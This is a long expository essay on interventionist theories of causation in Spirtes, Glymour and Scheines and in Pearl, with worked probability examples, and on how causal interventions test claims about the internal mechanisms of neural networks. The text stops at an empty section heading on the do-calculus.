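# Interventionist theories of causation in Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines and in Pearl, and their use in testing neural network mechanisms

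## Causes, interventions and neural networks: the background

On an interventionist theory of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside, while leaving the rest of the system alone, would change the second. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists worked out exact versions of this idea for subjects such as epidemiology and economics, where the experiments researchers want to run are often unethical or impossible. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, have since adopted the theory. They can run almost any experiment on the inside of a network, but they need an account of what the results prove.

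### Observing a value and setting it

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause one. Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so anyone who watches the needle learns something about the pressure and therefore about the weather. When a finger pushes the needle, its position depends on the finger instead of the pressure, and the push does not change the weather.

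Air pressure and barometer readings predict each other well as long as nobody interferes with either. Spirtes (2009) points out in *A Tutorial On Causal Inference* that changing the pressure would change the reading, but after someone spins the dial, the new reading no longer indicates the pressure. Correlation is symmetric, so the correlation between the two cannot by itself show which causes the other.

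On the interventionist view, X causes Y if some outside setting of X would change Y. Nobody has to carry the setting out, so the moon causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. A single setting that makes a difference is enough, so a volume knob whose upper half does nothing still controls the volume. Most of the difficulty is in defining "outside", which has taken philosophers several conditions. For example, a setting that itself depended on the air pressure would spoil the barometer test.

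### Variables, causal graphs and hard interventions

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as the air pressure, the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a day, or whether a wire carries a current. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines chose an electronic "and" gate as their first example in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993, second edition 2000) because almost everyone can agree about what causes what in it. The gate has two incoming wires and one outgoing wire. The outgoing wire carries a current only if both incoming wires do, and the state of each incoming wire is a cause of the state of the outgoing one.

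A causal graph is a diagram of such facts. It has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. The graph of the gate has three nodes and two arrows, both pointing to the outgoing wire. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are listed. If the list holds only the striking of a match and the flame, the strike is the flame's parent. If the heat of the sulphur on the match tip is added to the list, the strike becomes the parent of the heat and the heat becomes the parent of the flame, although the match itself has not changed.

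The arrows show the direction of causation, which an equation alone does not. Suppose a device outputs a voltage equal to the sum of two input voltages, X3 = X1 + X2. We can rearrange this as X2 = X3 − X1, which is just as true, but the output voltage does not cause the input voltage.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value from outside the system. This cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves every other rule in the system unchanged. On the graph, this means deleting only the arrows that point into the variable. Intervening on the barometer's needle deletes the arrow from pressure to needle but keeps the one from pressure to storm. No arrow leaves the needle, so nothing else changes. Scheines gives a parallel example in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*. Smoking causes both yellowed fingers and lung cancer, but intervening on the stains would change neither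 a person's smoking nor their risk of cancer. Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes, though one can still infer causes from effects, as when stained fingers suggest that someone smokes.

Spirtes and colleagues compare a ban on smoking with a tax on cigarettes. A ban that everybody obeys removes the arrow from income to smoking, because nobody smokes, whatever their income. A tax changes how much people smoke at a given income but leaves the arrow in place. The tax is a soft intervention, which replaces the rule for a variable without necessarily cutting the variable off from its causes.

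### From human agency to interventions

The idea that a cause is something we can use to change its effect is older than this formal work. R. G. Collingwood and Georg Henrik von Wright built philosophical theories on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the most attention to the version by Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993). On their account, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They hoped to define causation in terms of an experience everyone has from childhood, that of doing one thing and thereby achieving another.

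Defining causation in terms of free action faces two difficulties. The first is that some causes are beyond any agent's control. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and no agent can move continental plates. Menzies and Price replied that the earthquake resembles situations that people can manipulate, such as seismologists' simulations. But a simulation resembles an earthquake in the relevant respect only if the same causes are at work in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation they had set out to define. The second difficulty seems more damaging, because it arises even where agents can act. If someone watches the air pressure and freely chooses to move a barometer's needle to match it, the needle's position will still correlate with storms even though it doesn't cause them, so acting freely is not enough to test for causation.

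The fault in that case was that the setting of the needle depended on the pressure, and the later theories state this fault without mentioning people or freedom. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the formal treatment of interventions to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold in 1960. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines then developed it with graphs and probabilities, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did so with equations in *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009). For all of them, an intervention is an event with the right causal features, whoever or whatever produces it, so a natural event can count as one. But this makes "intervention" itself a causal notion, so it can't be used to define causation in non-causal terms. That did not trouble Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who wrote "We advocate no definition of causation" and studied what one can predict. Price has since argued that the agency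 theory is closer to the interventionism of the philosopher James Woodward than Woodward believes, so the later theories may differ less from the agency theory than this history suggests.

### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture, or numbers that stand for the words of a sentence. The network consists of units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. In the simplest kind of network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, a number specific to the connection between that input and that unit. The unit adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and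 so on to the last layer, which gives the output. An image classifier outputs a score for each possible label, and a language model outputs a score for each possible next piece of text.

The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations vary with the input. A training procedure sets the weights of a large network. It runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The people who run the procedure choose the examples and the arrangement of the layers, but they do not specify how the trained network should solve its task, and often they do not know how it does so.

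### Why the weights and the outputs do not settle the matter

A post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a very small network to explain the problem. The network adds three numbers, with one layer of three units between input and output. Even if it never makes a mistake, one may still ask how it computes the sum. A natural guess is that it adds the first two numbers, carries the third along separately, and then adds it to their sum.

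It is easy to write down weights for which this guess is right, and just as easy to write down others for which it is wrong. Call the three numbers a, b and c, take them to be positive, and let every weight be 0 or 1:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | a + b | b + c |
| Second unit | c | a |
| Third unit | a + b | a + b |
| Output | first unit + second unit | first unit + second unit |

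In both networks, the connection from the third unit to the output has weight 0. On the input 1, 3, 5, the units have values 4, 5 and 4 in network A and 8, 1 and 4 in network B, and both networks output 9. They also give the same output as each other on every other input, so testing only inputs and outputs cannot show that the guess is true of A and false of B.

Looking at the weights is enough to understand a network with three units, but it does not help with the billions of weights in a large language model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can account for everything it does in terms of weights and activations. They lack a description in terms that a person can follow. Geiger and colleagues compare this to the weather or an economy, where many small variables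 interact and the quantities people care about are spread over many of them at once. They warn against "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection with what goes on inside the network.

Such a story can do harm even when the outputs are perfect. Networks A and B will always be equivalent, but two trained networks may agree on every test item and differ on untested kinds of input. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab report that a trained network can have a perfect score on its task and still fail to behave as the proposed algorithm would when they intervene on its activations. Whether a system is safe to deploy, or treats all groups fairly, depends largely on how it handles inputs it has not yet received.

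Finding an algorithm's intermediate results among a network's activations does not show that the network uses them to produce its output. Researchers look for such results with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some quantity from the activations of the network under study. If the guess about the adding network were right, the sum a + b ought to be somewhere inside it. A probe would find that sum in network B, because the third unit holds a + b. The unit's activation also correlates with the output, since larger values of a and b give larger totals. But the guess is false of network B. On the input 1, 3, 5, setting the third unit to 100 leaves the answer at 9, while setting the first unit to 100 changes it to 101.

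The third unit of network B is like a barometer needle. The inputs drive both the unit and the output, but the unit has no meaningful effect on the output. An activation can therefore contain information that the network never uses. This should be common in trained networks too, because every activation depends on the input, and much of the information in the input will leave some trace in the activations whether or not a later layer uses it. A successful probe is a form of observation, so it can't establish on its own that the network uses the information it finds. The Stanford AI Lab researchers use probes to narrow down where to look, then intervene to test whether what they have found affects the network's output.

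Neural networks are easier to experiment on than the weather. Researchers can record every activation exactly, set any activation to any value, and rerun the network on the same input with everything else unchanged. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's internals can be tested more rigorously than claims about weather, brains or economies.

### "Mechanism" and "faithfulness"

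The word "mechanism" has one meaning in the theory of causation and another in the study of neural networks. In Pearl's work, a mechanism is the rule that determines a single variable, such as the position of a barometer's needle given the air pressure, and a hard intervention replaces only that rule. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, the mechanism is the whole process that leads from input to output. A network with a million activations therefore has a million mechanisms in Pearl's sense, but perhaps only one for a given task in the other sense. Geiger and colleagues use both senses in the same paper.

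"Faithfulness" is the more likely of the two terms to mislead. For Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines it is a condition on data, which holds when the data show no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Scheines illustrates a violation with a deliberately absurd case. Smoking damages health, but suppose that it also made people exercise, and that exercise improved their health by exactly as much. Smoking and health would then show no association, although smoking affects health by two routes. In interpretability research, people call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network does, and "accuracy" is a safer word for that sense. If two routes through a network cancel, the network's activations will violate the faithfulness condition, but an accurate explanation still has to include both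 routes.

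## Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines: predicting the effect of a manipulation

Statistics collected without intervening describe the existing population, but a government considering a smoking ban needs figures for a population in which nobody smokes. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes and colleagues worked out when such figures can be calculated from existing statistics. The calculation requires a causal graph as well as the observed probabilities, and the two together are often enough.

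Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines take causation as a primitive relation between particular events. They assume that nothing causes itself, that a cause of an event's cause is also a cause of that event, and that two events never cause each other. Three further conditions connect causal graphs to probabilities and to the effects of a manipulation, which is their word for an intervention, whether hard or soft. They thought that philosophers with quite different views of causation could accept these conditions "with suitable metaphysical gyrations".

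### The causal Markov condition

A child catches chicken pox at her daycare centre and later develops a rash. Once we know she is infected, learning where she was exposed does not help us predict the rash, because exposure causes a rash only through infection. The causal Markov condition generalises this by stating that a variable is independent of everything it does not cause, given its direct causes. The condition has to exempt effects because scratching, which a rash causes, is evidence of a rash even among infected children.

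In the barometer example, the needle's position and the storm each have air pressure as their only parent. Among days with the same pressure, the needle therefore gives no information about storms. This inference holds only if the list of variables includes every common cause of two or more variables on it, a requirement Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call causal sufficiency. If we remove pressure from the list, the needle and the storm are still correlated, but nothing on the list accounts for the correlation.

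In support of the causal Markov condition, Spirtes and colleagues prove that it must hold if each variable is an exact function of its direct causes and some unmeasured influences, and each unmeasured influence acts on only one variable and is independent of all the others. They also appeal to practice. Researchers who find an association between treatment and recovery in a randomised trial look for a causal explanation of it. If associations did not need causal explanations, they write, "the central idea of experimental design will vanish".

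Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to this condition. In one adapted from Wesley Salmon, a cue ball strikes one or both of two other balls. Given only that there was some collision, learning that one ball dropped into its pocket changes the probability that the other did, although neither ball acted on the other. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "some collision" describes the common cause too coarsely, and that the two outcomes would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum. This seems right about billiards, but one can answer almost any counterexample in a similar way, usually by supposing a missing or finer variable, which makes the condition hard to refute. Spirtes and colleagues do accept one apparent failure, in quantum mechanics, where measurements on two distant particles can be correlated in a way that no common cause explains unless influences travel instantaneously.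 They keep the condition elsewhere, much as astronomers still compute orbits with classical physics.

### The product formula and d-separation

The causal Markov condition makes it possible to build the joint probability of all the variables from small pieces. By the ordinary rules of probability, the joint probability of A, B and C is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B), where the bar means "given". Now put the variables in an order in which causes come before their effects. Nothing earlier in the order is an effect of a later variable, so each factor can drop every earlier variable except the parents. The result is

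P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ).

A variable without parents contributes its plain probability. For the barometer, this gives

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

If each variable has two values, five numbers specify the three factors, whereas an arbitrary joint distribution over three such variables requires seven. The difference grows quickly as variables are added.

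The condition also has consequences that are hard to see when it is applied to one variable at a time. Pearl devised a graphical test, d-separation, that finds all of them. Spirtes and colleagues explain it by treating each path between two variables as a pipe, whichever way its arrows point, and each variable along the path as a valve. A valve starts open unless two arrows on the path point into it, which makes the variable a collider on that path. Conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at cases where it has a particular value, closes its valve if the variable is not a collider and opens it if it is. Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the collider's valve. If every path between two variables has a closed valve, the variables are d-separated, and the causal Markov condition implies that they are independent.

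Two independent causes can become dependent given their common effect, which is called a collider. For example, whether a car's battery is charged is independent of whether its tank is full, and both affect whether the car starts. If the car does not start, finding that the battery is charged makes an empty tank more likely.

### The Manipulation Theorem

The book's main example of a manipulation is a smoking ban, with three variables: drinking, smoking and cancer. Suppose that drinking affects both smoking and cancer, and that smoking affects cancer. To represent the ban, the authors add a policy variable, Ban Smoking, with an arrow into smoking. The variable is off in the actual population and on in the hypothetical one. They then distinguish three graphs:

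- The combined graph contains all four variables.
- The unmanipulated graph leaves out the policy variable and describes the actual population.
- The manipulated graph also leaves out the policy variable, but describes the population under the ban. If everyone obeys, it has no arrow from drinking to smoking.

Changing the policy variable counts as a manipulation if no variable in the system causes the policy variable and the change alters the system's probabilities. The Manipulation Theorem then gives the new joint probability as a product of two groups of factors:

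P_man(all variables) = ∏ P_man(X | parents of X in the manipulated graph), over the manipulated variables X, × ∏ P_unman(Y | parents of Y in the unmanipulated graph), over all other variables Y.

For a fully effective ban, this becomes

P_man(drinking, smoking, cancer) = P(drinking) × P_man(smoking) × P(cancer | drinking, smoking).

Only the factor for smoking is new, and under the ban it gives probability 1 to not smoking. The other factors stay the same because of the causal Markov condition. The policy variable is neither a parent nor an effect of cancer, so given drinking and smoking, cancer is independent of whether the ban is on. The same argument applies to drinking. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines conclude that the theorem needs no justification beyond the causal Markov condition. But they apply that condition to the combined graph, which already contains the assumption that the ban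 acts directly on smoking and nothing else. They admit that this knowledge must come from outside the data.

The theorem gives the cancer rate under the ban as an average of the rates among present non-smokers at each level of drinking, weighted by the share of the whole population that drinks at that level. Using the overall cancer rate among present non-smokers instead can be wrong, because they may drink less than other people, and the ban would turn heavier drinkers into non-smokers as well.

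The barometer example, with invented numbers, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the pressure is low with probability 0.3. The needle falls with probability 0.9 if the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm comes with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. Forcing the needle down replaces the needle's factor with 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Pressure | Storm | Needle falls by itself | Someone forces the needle down |
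|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216 | 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Low | No | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054 | 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Not low | Yes | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007 | 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Not low | No | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063 | 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Total | | 0.34 | 1 |

When we observe the needle fall, the probability of a storm is (0.216 + 0.007) / 0.34, or about 0.66. When someone forces the needle down, the probability of a storm is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer. The probabilities differ because an observed fall raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to about 0.79, while a forced one leaves it at 0.3. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, uses a double bar for the forced case, P(storm || needle down), and Pearl's do-operator serves the same purpose. The probability of a storm given low pressure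 is 0.8 whether we observe the low pressure or produce it, because no arrow in the graph points into the pressure.

These predictions depend on the graph as well as the probabilities. In a different graph, the needle causes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm. With suitable factors (a fall has probability 0.34, low pressure has probability 0.79 given a fall, and so on), this graph gives exactly the same joint probabilities for an undisturbed barometer. But on this graph, forcing the needle down would raise the probability of a storm to 0.66. No amount of data about undisturbed barometers could show which prediction is right.

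Even with good data, the theorem does not cover every change people might want to predict. A car's engine turns the wheels when the driver presses the accelerator, but the wheels turn the engine when the car rolls downhill, so no single graph describes both situations. The prediction can also fail when individuals affect one another. Spirtes and colleagues describe a study funded by car insurers that found higher death rates among occupants of smaller cars. Others used the study to argue that making the whole American fleet smaller would increase road deaths. But the danger of riding in a small car depends on the size of the other cars, and the policy would have changed those too.

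### Minimality, faithfulness and cancelling paths

The Manipulation Theorem assumes that the graph is known. When the graph has to be discovered from data, the causal Markov condition rules out too few graphs, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and is therefore compatible with any data. The minimality condition rules out some of the graphs that remain. It holds if deleting any arrows from the graph would violate the causal Markov condition. Suppose we add an arrow from the needle to the storm in the barometer graph. The data still satisfy the causal Markov condition, but they would also satisfy it without the extra arrow, so the larger graph violates minimality. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines justify the condition on the grounds that each direct causal connection should prevent some independence that would otherwise hold. They conjecture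 that minimality holds in all the systems built from exact functions and unmeasured influences.

The faithfulness condition, which allows no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies, is stronger. Together with the causal Markov condition it entails minimality, but a graph can satisfy those two and still violate faithfulness. This happens when two causal paths cancel, as they did in Scheines's example of smoking and exercise. The following equations show the arithmetic:

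Z = X + noise

Y = 2X − 2Z + other noise

X acts on Y directly with weight 2. It also acts through Z, with weight 1 from X to Z and −2 from Z to Y, so the indirect effect is 1 × (−2) = −2 and the total effect is zero. Substituting the equation for Z into the one for Y removes X and leaves only the noise terms, so X and Y are independent. Even a randomised experiment on X alone would find no effect. But if an experimenter held Z fixed, raising X by one would raise Y by two. X is therefore a direct cause of Y by Spirtes's definition, which requires Y's probabilities to differ between two manipulations that set every variable except Y and differ only in the value they give X.

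The graph satisfies minimality, since deleting any of its three arrows would imply an independence that the data do not show. It violates faithfulness because X and Y are independent although an arrow joins them. X and Y become dependent given Z, and the only graph of these three variables that is faithful to such data is X → Z ← Y. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would therefore miss the arrow between X and Y, and would also conclude that Y causes Z, when in fact Z causes Y.

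Spirtes and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, using medical data that the statistician Edward Simpson invented in 1951. Among the men, 8 of 13 survive with treatment and 4 of 7 without it. Among the women, 12 of 27 survive with treatment and 2 of 5 without it. Treatment is associated with better survival in both groups, but overall exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survive. The only graph faithful to these figures has treatment and survival as causes of a patient's sex. Anyone would reject that graph, but only because they already know that treatment and survival don't affect a patient's sex.

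Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines reply that exact cancellation has measure zero. If a is the direct weight and b and c are the weights on the path through Z, the effects cancel only when a + bc = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume, so weights drawn from any smooth probability distribution have zero probability of landing exactly on it. The book proves a general version of this for linear models, covering every correlation or partial correlation that is zero without the graph implying it. Scheines adds that scientists in every field prefer to explain a regularity by the structure of a system rather than by a lucky choice of numbers, and that the faithfulness condition states this preference precisely.

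The theorem covers only linear models. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines expected a similar result for variables with a finite number of values but had not attempted a proof. I think a more important limit is the assumption that nothing sets the weights so that effects cancel. For example, an open window cools a room directly but also warms it by making the thermostat turn up the heating, and a good thermostat is designed to make these effects cancel. In his tutorial, Spirtes accepts that researchers should not assume faithfulness if they have reason to expect equality constraints on the weights, or if some variables exactly determine others.

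Exact determination can violate the faithfulness condition even when no effects cancel. If A fixes the value of B, then B provides no further information about C once A is known, even if B is a direct cause of C. Trained neural networks contain many such relations, since each activation is an exact function of its parents.

The measure-zero argument also covers only exact cancellation, but near-cancellation is a problem too when samples are finite. If the last weight in the example were −1.9 instead of −2, the total effect would be 0.1, which could easily be mistaken for zero in a small sample. Near-cancellations fill a volume of the parameter space, so they have a positive probability. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues note in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that results about searches over very large numbers of variables rely on a stronger version of the faithfulness condition.

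### Finding graphs without experiments

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wanted these conditions so that they could find causal graphs from data when nobody can run the experiments. Their best-known method, the PC algorithm, begins with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between two variables if they are independent, then if they are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two neighbours, and so on. Next it looks for trios X – Y – Z in which no line joins X and Z. If Y was not among the variables that made X and Z independent, Y must be a collider, and the algorithm turns both lines into arrows pointing at Y. It then adds any further arrows needed to avoid creating a new collider or a loop. The remaining lines stay undirected, so the output usually represents several graphs that imply the same independences. If the true graph has no loops, the causal Markov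 and faithfulness conditions hold, and the data include every common cause, then with enough data the true graph will be one of these graphs.

The algorithm, applied to the barometer, would delete the line between needle and storm because the two are independent given the pressure. It could not determine the direction of the two remaining lines, because three graphs fit. In one of them, forcing the needle down makes a storm more likely. Someone can exclude that graph only by already knowing that barometers do not affect the weather.

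Colliders allow firmer conclusions. Scheines considers three variables where the first two are independent and there are no other independences. Nine graphs are compatible with this under the causal Markov condition, and adding faithfulness leaves only the one in which the first two variables both cause the third. But if there might be unmeasured common causes, it follows only that the third variable causes neither of the others.

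Assuming faithfulness can even lead to the conclusion that there are no unmeasured common causes. Suppose we know the order in time of three variables, and the first and third are independent given the second. The causal Markov and faithfulness conditions then imply that the second causes the third and that the two have no unmeasured common cause. Scheines reports that the epidemiologist James Robins would rather give up the faithfulness condition than accept this result, because he believes that data in his field always have unmeasured common causes. The measure-zero argument does not obviously answer his objection, because although an exact cancellation is improbable, Robins thinks it is also improbable that two health variables have no unmeasured common cause.

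One experiment offers some support for the method. Rick Linthurst measured the mass of Spartina, a salt-marsh grass, and fourteen properties of the soil at nine sites in North Carolina. Standard regression methods gave conflicting results about which properties mattered. One selected potassium and copper, and others selected acidity, magnesium, calcium and copper. When Spirtes and colleagues ran the PC algorithm on the data, only acidity had a direct connection to the mass of the grass. This implied that changing the other properties would make no difference to the mass if acidity were held at values like those in the sample, which were nearly all below pH 5 or above pH 7. Linthurst had also grown the grass in a greenhouse at pH 4, 6 and 8. Salinity had little effect at pH 4 and 8, as the analysis implied, but it did affect growth at pH 6, a value that was rare in the field data.

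This agreement is encouraging but limited. The greenhouse experiment varied only two of the fourteen soil properties, acidity and saltiness, so it could not test what the algorithm implied about the other twelve. Linthurst had also finished the experiment more than a decade before the algorithm existed, so the algorithm did not predict the result in advance. And the algorithm worked with the variables Linthurst had chosen to measure. A search can go wrong if the variables are badly chosen, a problem Spirtes took up in later work.

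## Pearl: structural equations, the do-operator and counterfactuals

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give each variable a probability distribution conditional on its parents. Pearl begins with an equation for each variable and derives the probabilities from the equations. Under the same assumptions about a population, the two frameworks give the same predictions for a hard intervention. But Pearl can also use his equations to work out what would have happened in a single case, such as one patient's illness or one run of a neural network.

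### Equations as mechanisms

The geneticist Sewall Wright wrote causal claims as equations in the 1920s. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates the method with a disease and one of its symptoms:

Y = βX + U

X is the severity of the disease, Y is the severity of the symptom, and β is a fixed number. U, the error term, stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The equation alone does not show which variable is the cause, so Wright drew a diagram beside it with an arrow from X to Y. Pearl treats the equation as a rule for assigning a value to Y from X and U, not for assigning a value to X from Y.

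Pearl kept Wright's combination of equations and arrows but allowed the equations to take any form. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as having four parts:

- background variables, including the error terms, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model explains
- a function for each explained variable, which gives its value from its parents and its error term
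- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The functions are exact, so all the randomness comes from the background variables. If the graph has no loops, the values of the background variables fix the values of all the others. The barometer needs three equations:

pressure = f(U₁)

needle = g(pressure, U₂)

storm = h(pressure, U₃)

U₂ might include friction in the barometer, and U₃ might include humidity. Error terms represent real influences, such as genes or income, and may be correlated with the causes in the equation. Regression residuals, by contrast, are what remains after fitting a line to the data, and are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction.

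The equation for the storm includes pressure but not the needle. Including pressure only allows for an effect, which might be small. Leaving out the needle is a stronger claim, because it means moving the needle makes no difference to the storm as long as the pressure and U₃ stay the same.

Each equation must also be autonomous, meaning it would still hold if any of the other equations changed. The equation for the storm is autonomous because low pressure would still bring storms if someone glued the barometer needle in place. An equation that predicted storms from the needle might fit years of records, but it would fail once the needle was glued. Pearl took this requirement from econometrics, and he called his theory of counterfactuals "structural" in honour of the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

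### Replacing an equation

To represent do(X = x), Pearl replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps the other equations and the distribution of the error terms the same. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y in this modified model. For example, forcing the barometer's needle down replaces the second equation with "needle = down" and leaves the equation for the storm unchanged.

Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. X is the sum of the two numbers rolled, and Y is the first number minus the second. If we observe that X is 2, we know that both dice show 1, so Y must be 0. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, this replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and leaves the dice alone. Y is then 0 with probability 1/6, the same as without the intervention.

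The definition also shows what β means in Wright's equation. Under do(X = x), the symptom Y is βx + U, so raising X by one raises Y by β. This is true even if the factors behind the disease are correlated with U, but that correlation changes the slope of a regression of Y on X. If β is 0.3, X has variance 1, and the error terms of X and Y have a covariance of 0.4, the slope is 0.7. Patients with severe disease tend to have other influences that make the symptom worse, and the slope includes the effect of those influences. A doctor who took 0.7 for the effect of the disease would expect more than twice the relief that curing it would bring.

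### Two systems that fit the same data

Two sets of equations can fit all possible observations equally well and still disagree about an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three measured variables, X, Y and Z. The first system is

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

and the second is

Y = aX + U

Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V.

Substituting the equation for Y into the first equation for Z gives Z = bX + c(aX + U) + V. This rearranges to Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), which is the second equation for Z. Both systems therefore give the same values of Y and Z for any values of X, U and V, but Y is a direct cause of Z in the first system and has no effect on Z in the second.

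Suppose that a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, so that d = 7 and W = 3U + V. In a case where X = 1, U = 1 and V = 0, the results are:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Y, undisturbed | 3 | 3 |
| Z, undisturbed | 10 | 10 |
| Z after do(Y = 0) | 1 | 10 |

In both systems, Y and Z are correlated among cases with the same X. This is because Y affects Z in the first system, and because Y and Z share an unmeasured common cause, U, in the second. A researcher who assumed causal sufficiency would reject the second system, but could not test that assumption with further records of X, Y and Z. An experiment that set Y would distinguish the two systems.

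The two systems also differ in which of their equations are autonomous. If the first system is correct, the coefficient d in the second depends on a, the effect of X on Y. If someone prevented X from affecting Y, so that a fell from 2 to 0, d would fall from 7 to 1. A change in how Y depends on X would therefore make the second system's equation for Z false, even though Y does not appear in that equation.

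Pearl argues that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. A large enough sample usually corrects a poor initial guess about a statistical quantity, but not a mistaken belief about what causes what. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) likewise begins from the point that predicting the results of interventions requires more assumptions than describing associations does.

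### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. At the level of association, we ask what we can infer about Y from observing X. At the level of intervention, we ask what would happen to Y if someone set X. At the level of counterfactuals, we know what happened in some case and ask what would have happened if X had been different.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, while every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others do. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have. The model's probabilities give these figures for 10,000 patients:

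| | Drug, survived | Drug, died | No drug, survived | No drug, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 0 | 245 | 105 |
| Not resistant | 0 | 750 | 2,025 | 4,725 |

Among the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, which makes the drug look very effective. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive (the 2,500 resistant patients). If nobody took it, 40% would survive. The association is misleading because most of the people who received the drug were resistant.

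The counterfactual questions concern patients whose outcomes we already know. Of the 4,830 who died without the drug, only the 105 who were resistant, about 2%, would have survived if they had taken it. Of the 2,270 who survived without it, the 2,025 who were not resistant, about 89%, would have died if they had taken it. The doctors were therefore right to withhold the drug from most of these patients, and giving it to everyone would still be disastrous.

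A randomised trial of the drug would find survival rates of about 25% and 40%, but it could not by itself give the counterfactual figures. Pearl points out that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. If equal numbers die in both arms of a trial, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill as many others.

### Computing a counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, we can compute a counterfactual in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

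1. Use what happened to infer the error terms.
2. Replace the equation for the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Recompute the other variables with the same error terms.

Suppose the equation is Y = 2X + U, and we observed X = 1 and Y = 5. The first step gives U = 5 − 2 = 3. The second replaces the equation for X with X = 0. The third gives Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, so Y would have been 3 if X had been 0.

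This answer depends on what we know about the particular case. If U averages zero in the population, then setting X to 0 for everyone would give an average Y of 0. In this case U was 3, and we keep U at 3 when we compute the counterfactual.

The first step often yields only probabilities. In the drug example, given that a patient died without the drug, the probability that the patient was resistant is 105/4,830. The other two steps give the same probability that the patient would have survived with the drug.

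The statistician Philip Dawid has objected to assigning probabilities to claims such as "this patient would live with the drug and die without it", because nobody can observe both outcomes. Pearl replies that each outcome belongs to its own modified model, and that both models have the same error terms. In the example, the claim is true of the resistant patients who would not survive unaided, 7.5% of the population. This reply gives the claim a clear meaning, but not a way to find out whether it is true.

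Bareinboim and colleagues use two models to show how serious this problem can be. In both, one fair coin decides whether a patient receives a treatment, and a second affects the outcome. In the first model, patients recover if the second coin lands heads and die if it lands tails, whether or not they were treated. In the second model, treated patients recover and untreated patients die if the coin lands heads, and the reverse happens if it lands tails.

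In both models, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, whether researchers observe the treatment or assign it. Suppose a treated patient has died, which means the second coin landed tails. In the first model, the patient would have died without the treatment too, while in the second the patient would have recovered without it. Researchers cannot tell which model is right by observing treatment and outcome or by experimenting on them.

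Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that such disagreements are normal. The models in which observations determine the answer to every question about interventions, or experiments determine the answer to every counterfactual, have measure zero, like the exact cancellations in the argument for the faithfulness condition. One of their exceptions is a model in which Y always equals X. Experiments on this model show that setting X fixes Y with certainty, so Y must respond to X in the same way in every individual case, which determines the counterfactuals too.

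### What the do-calculus is for

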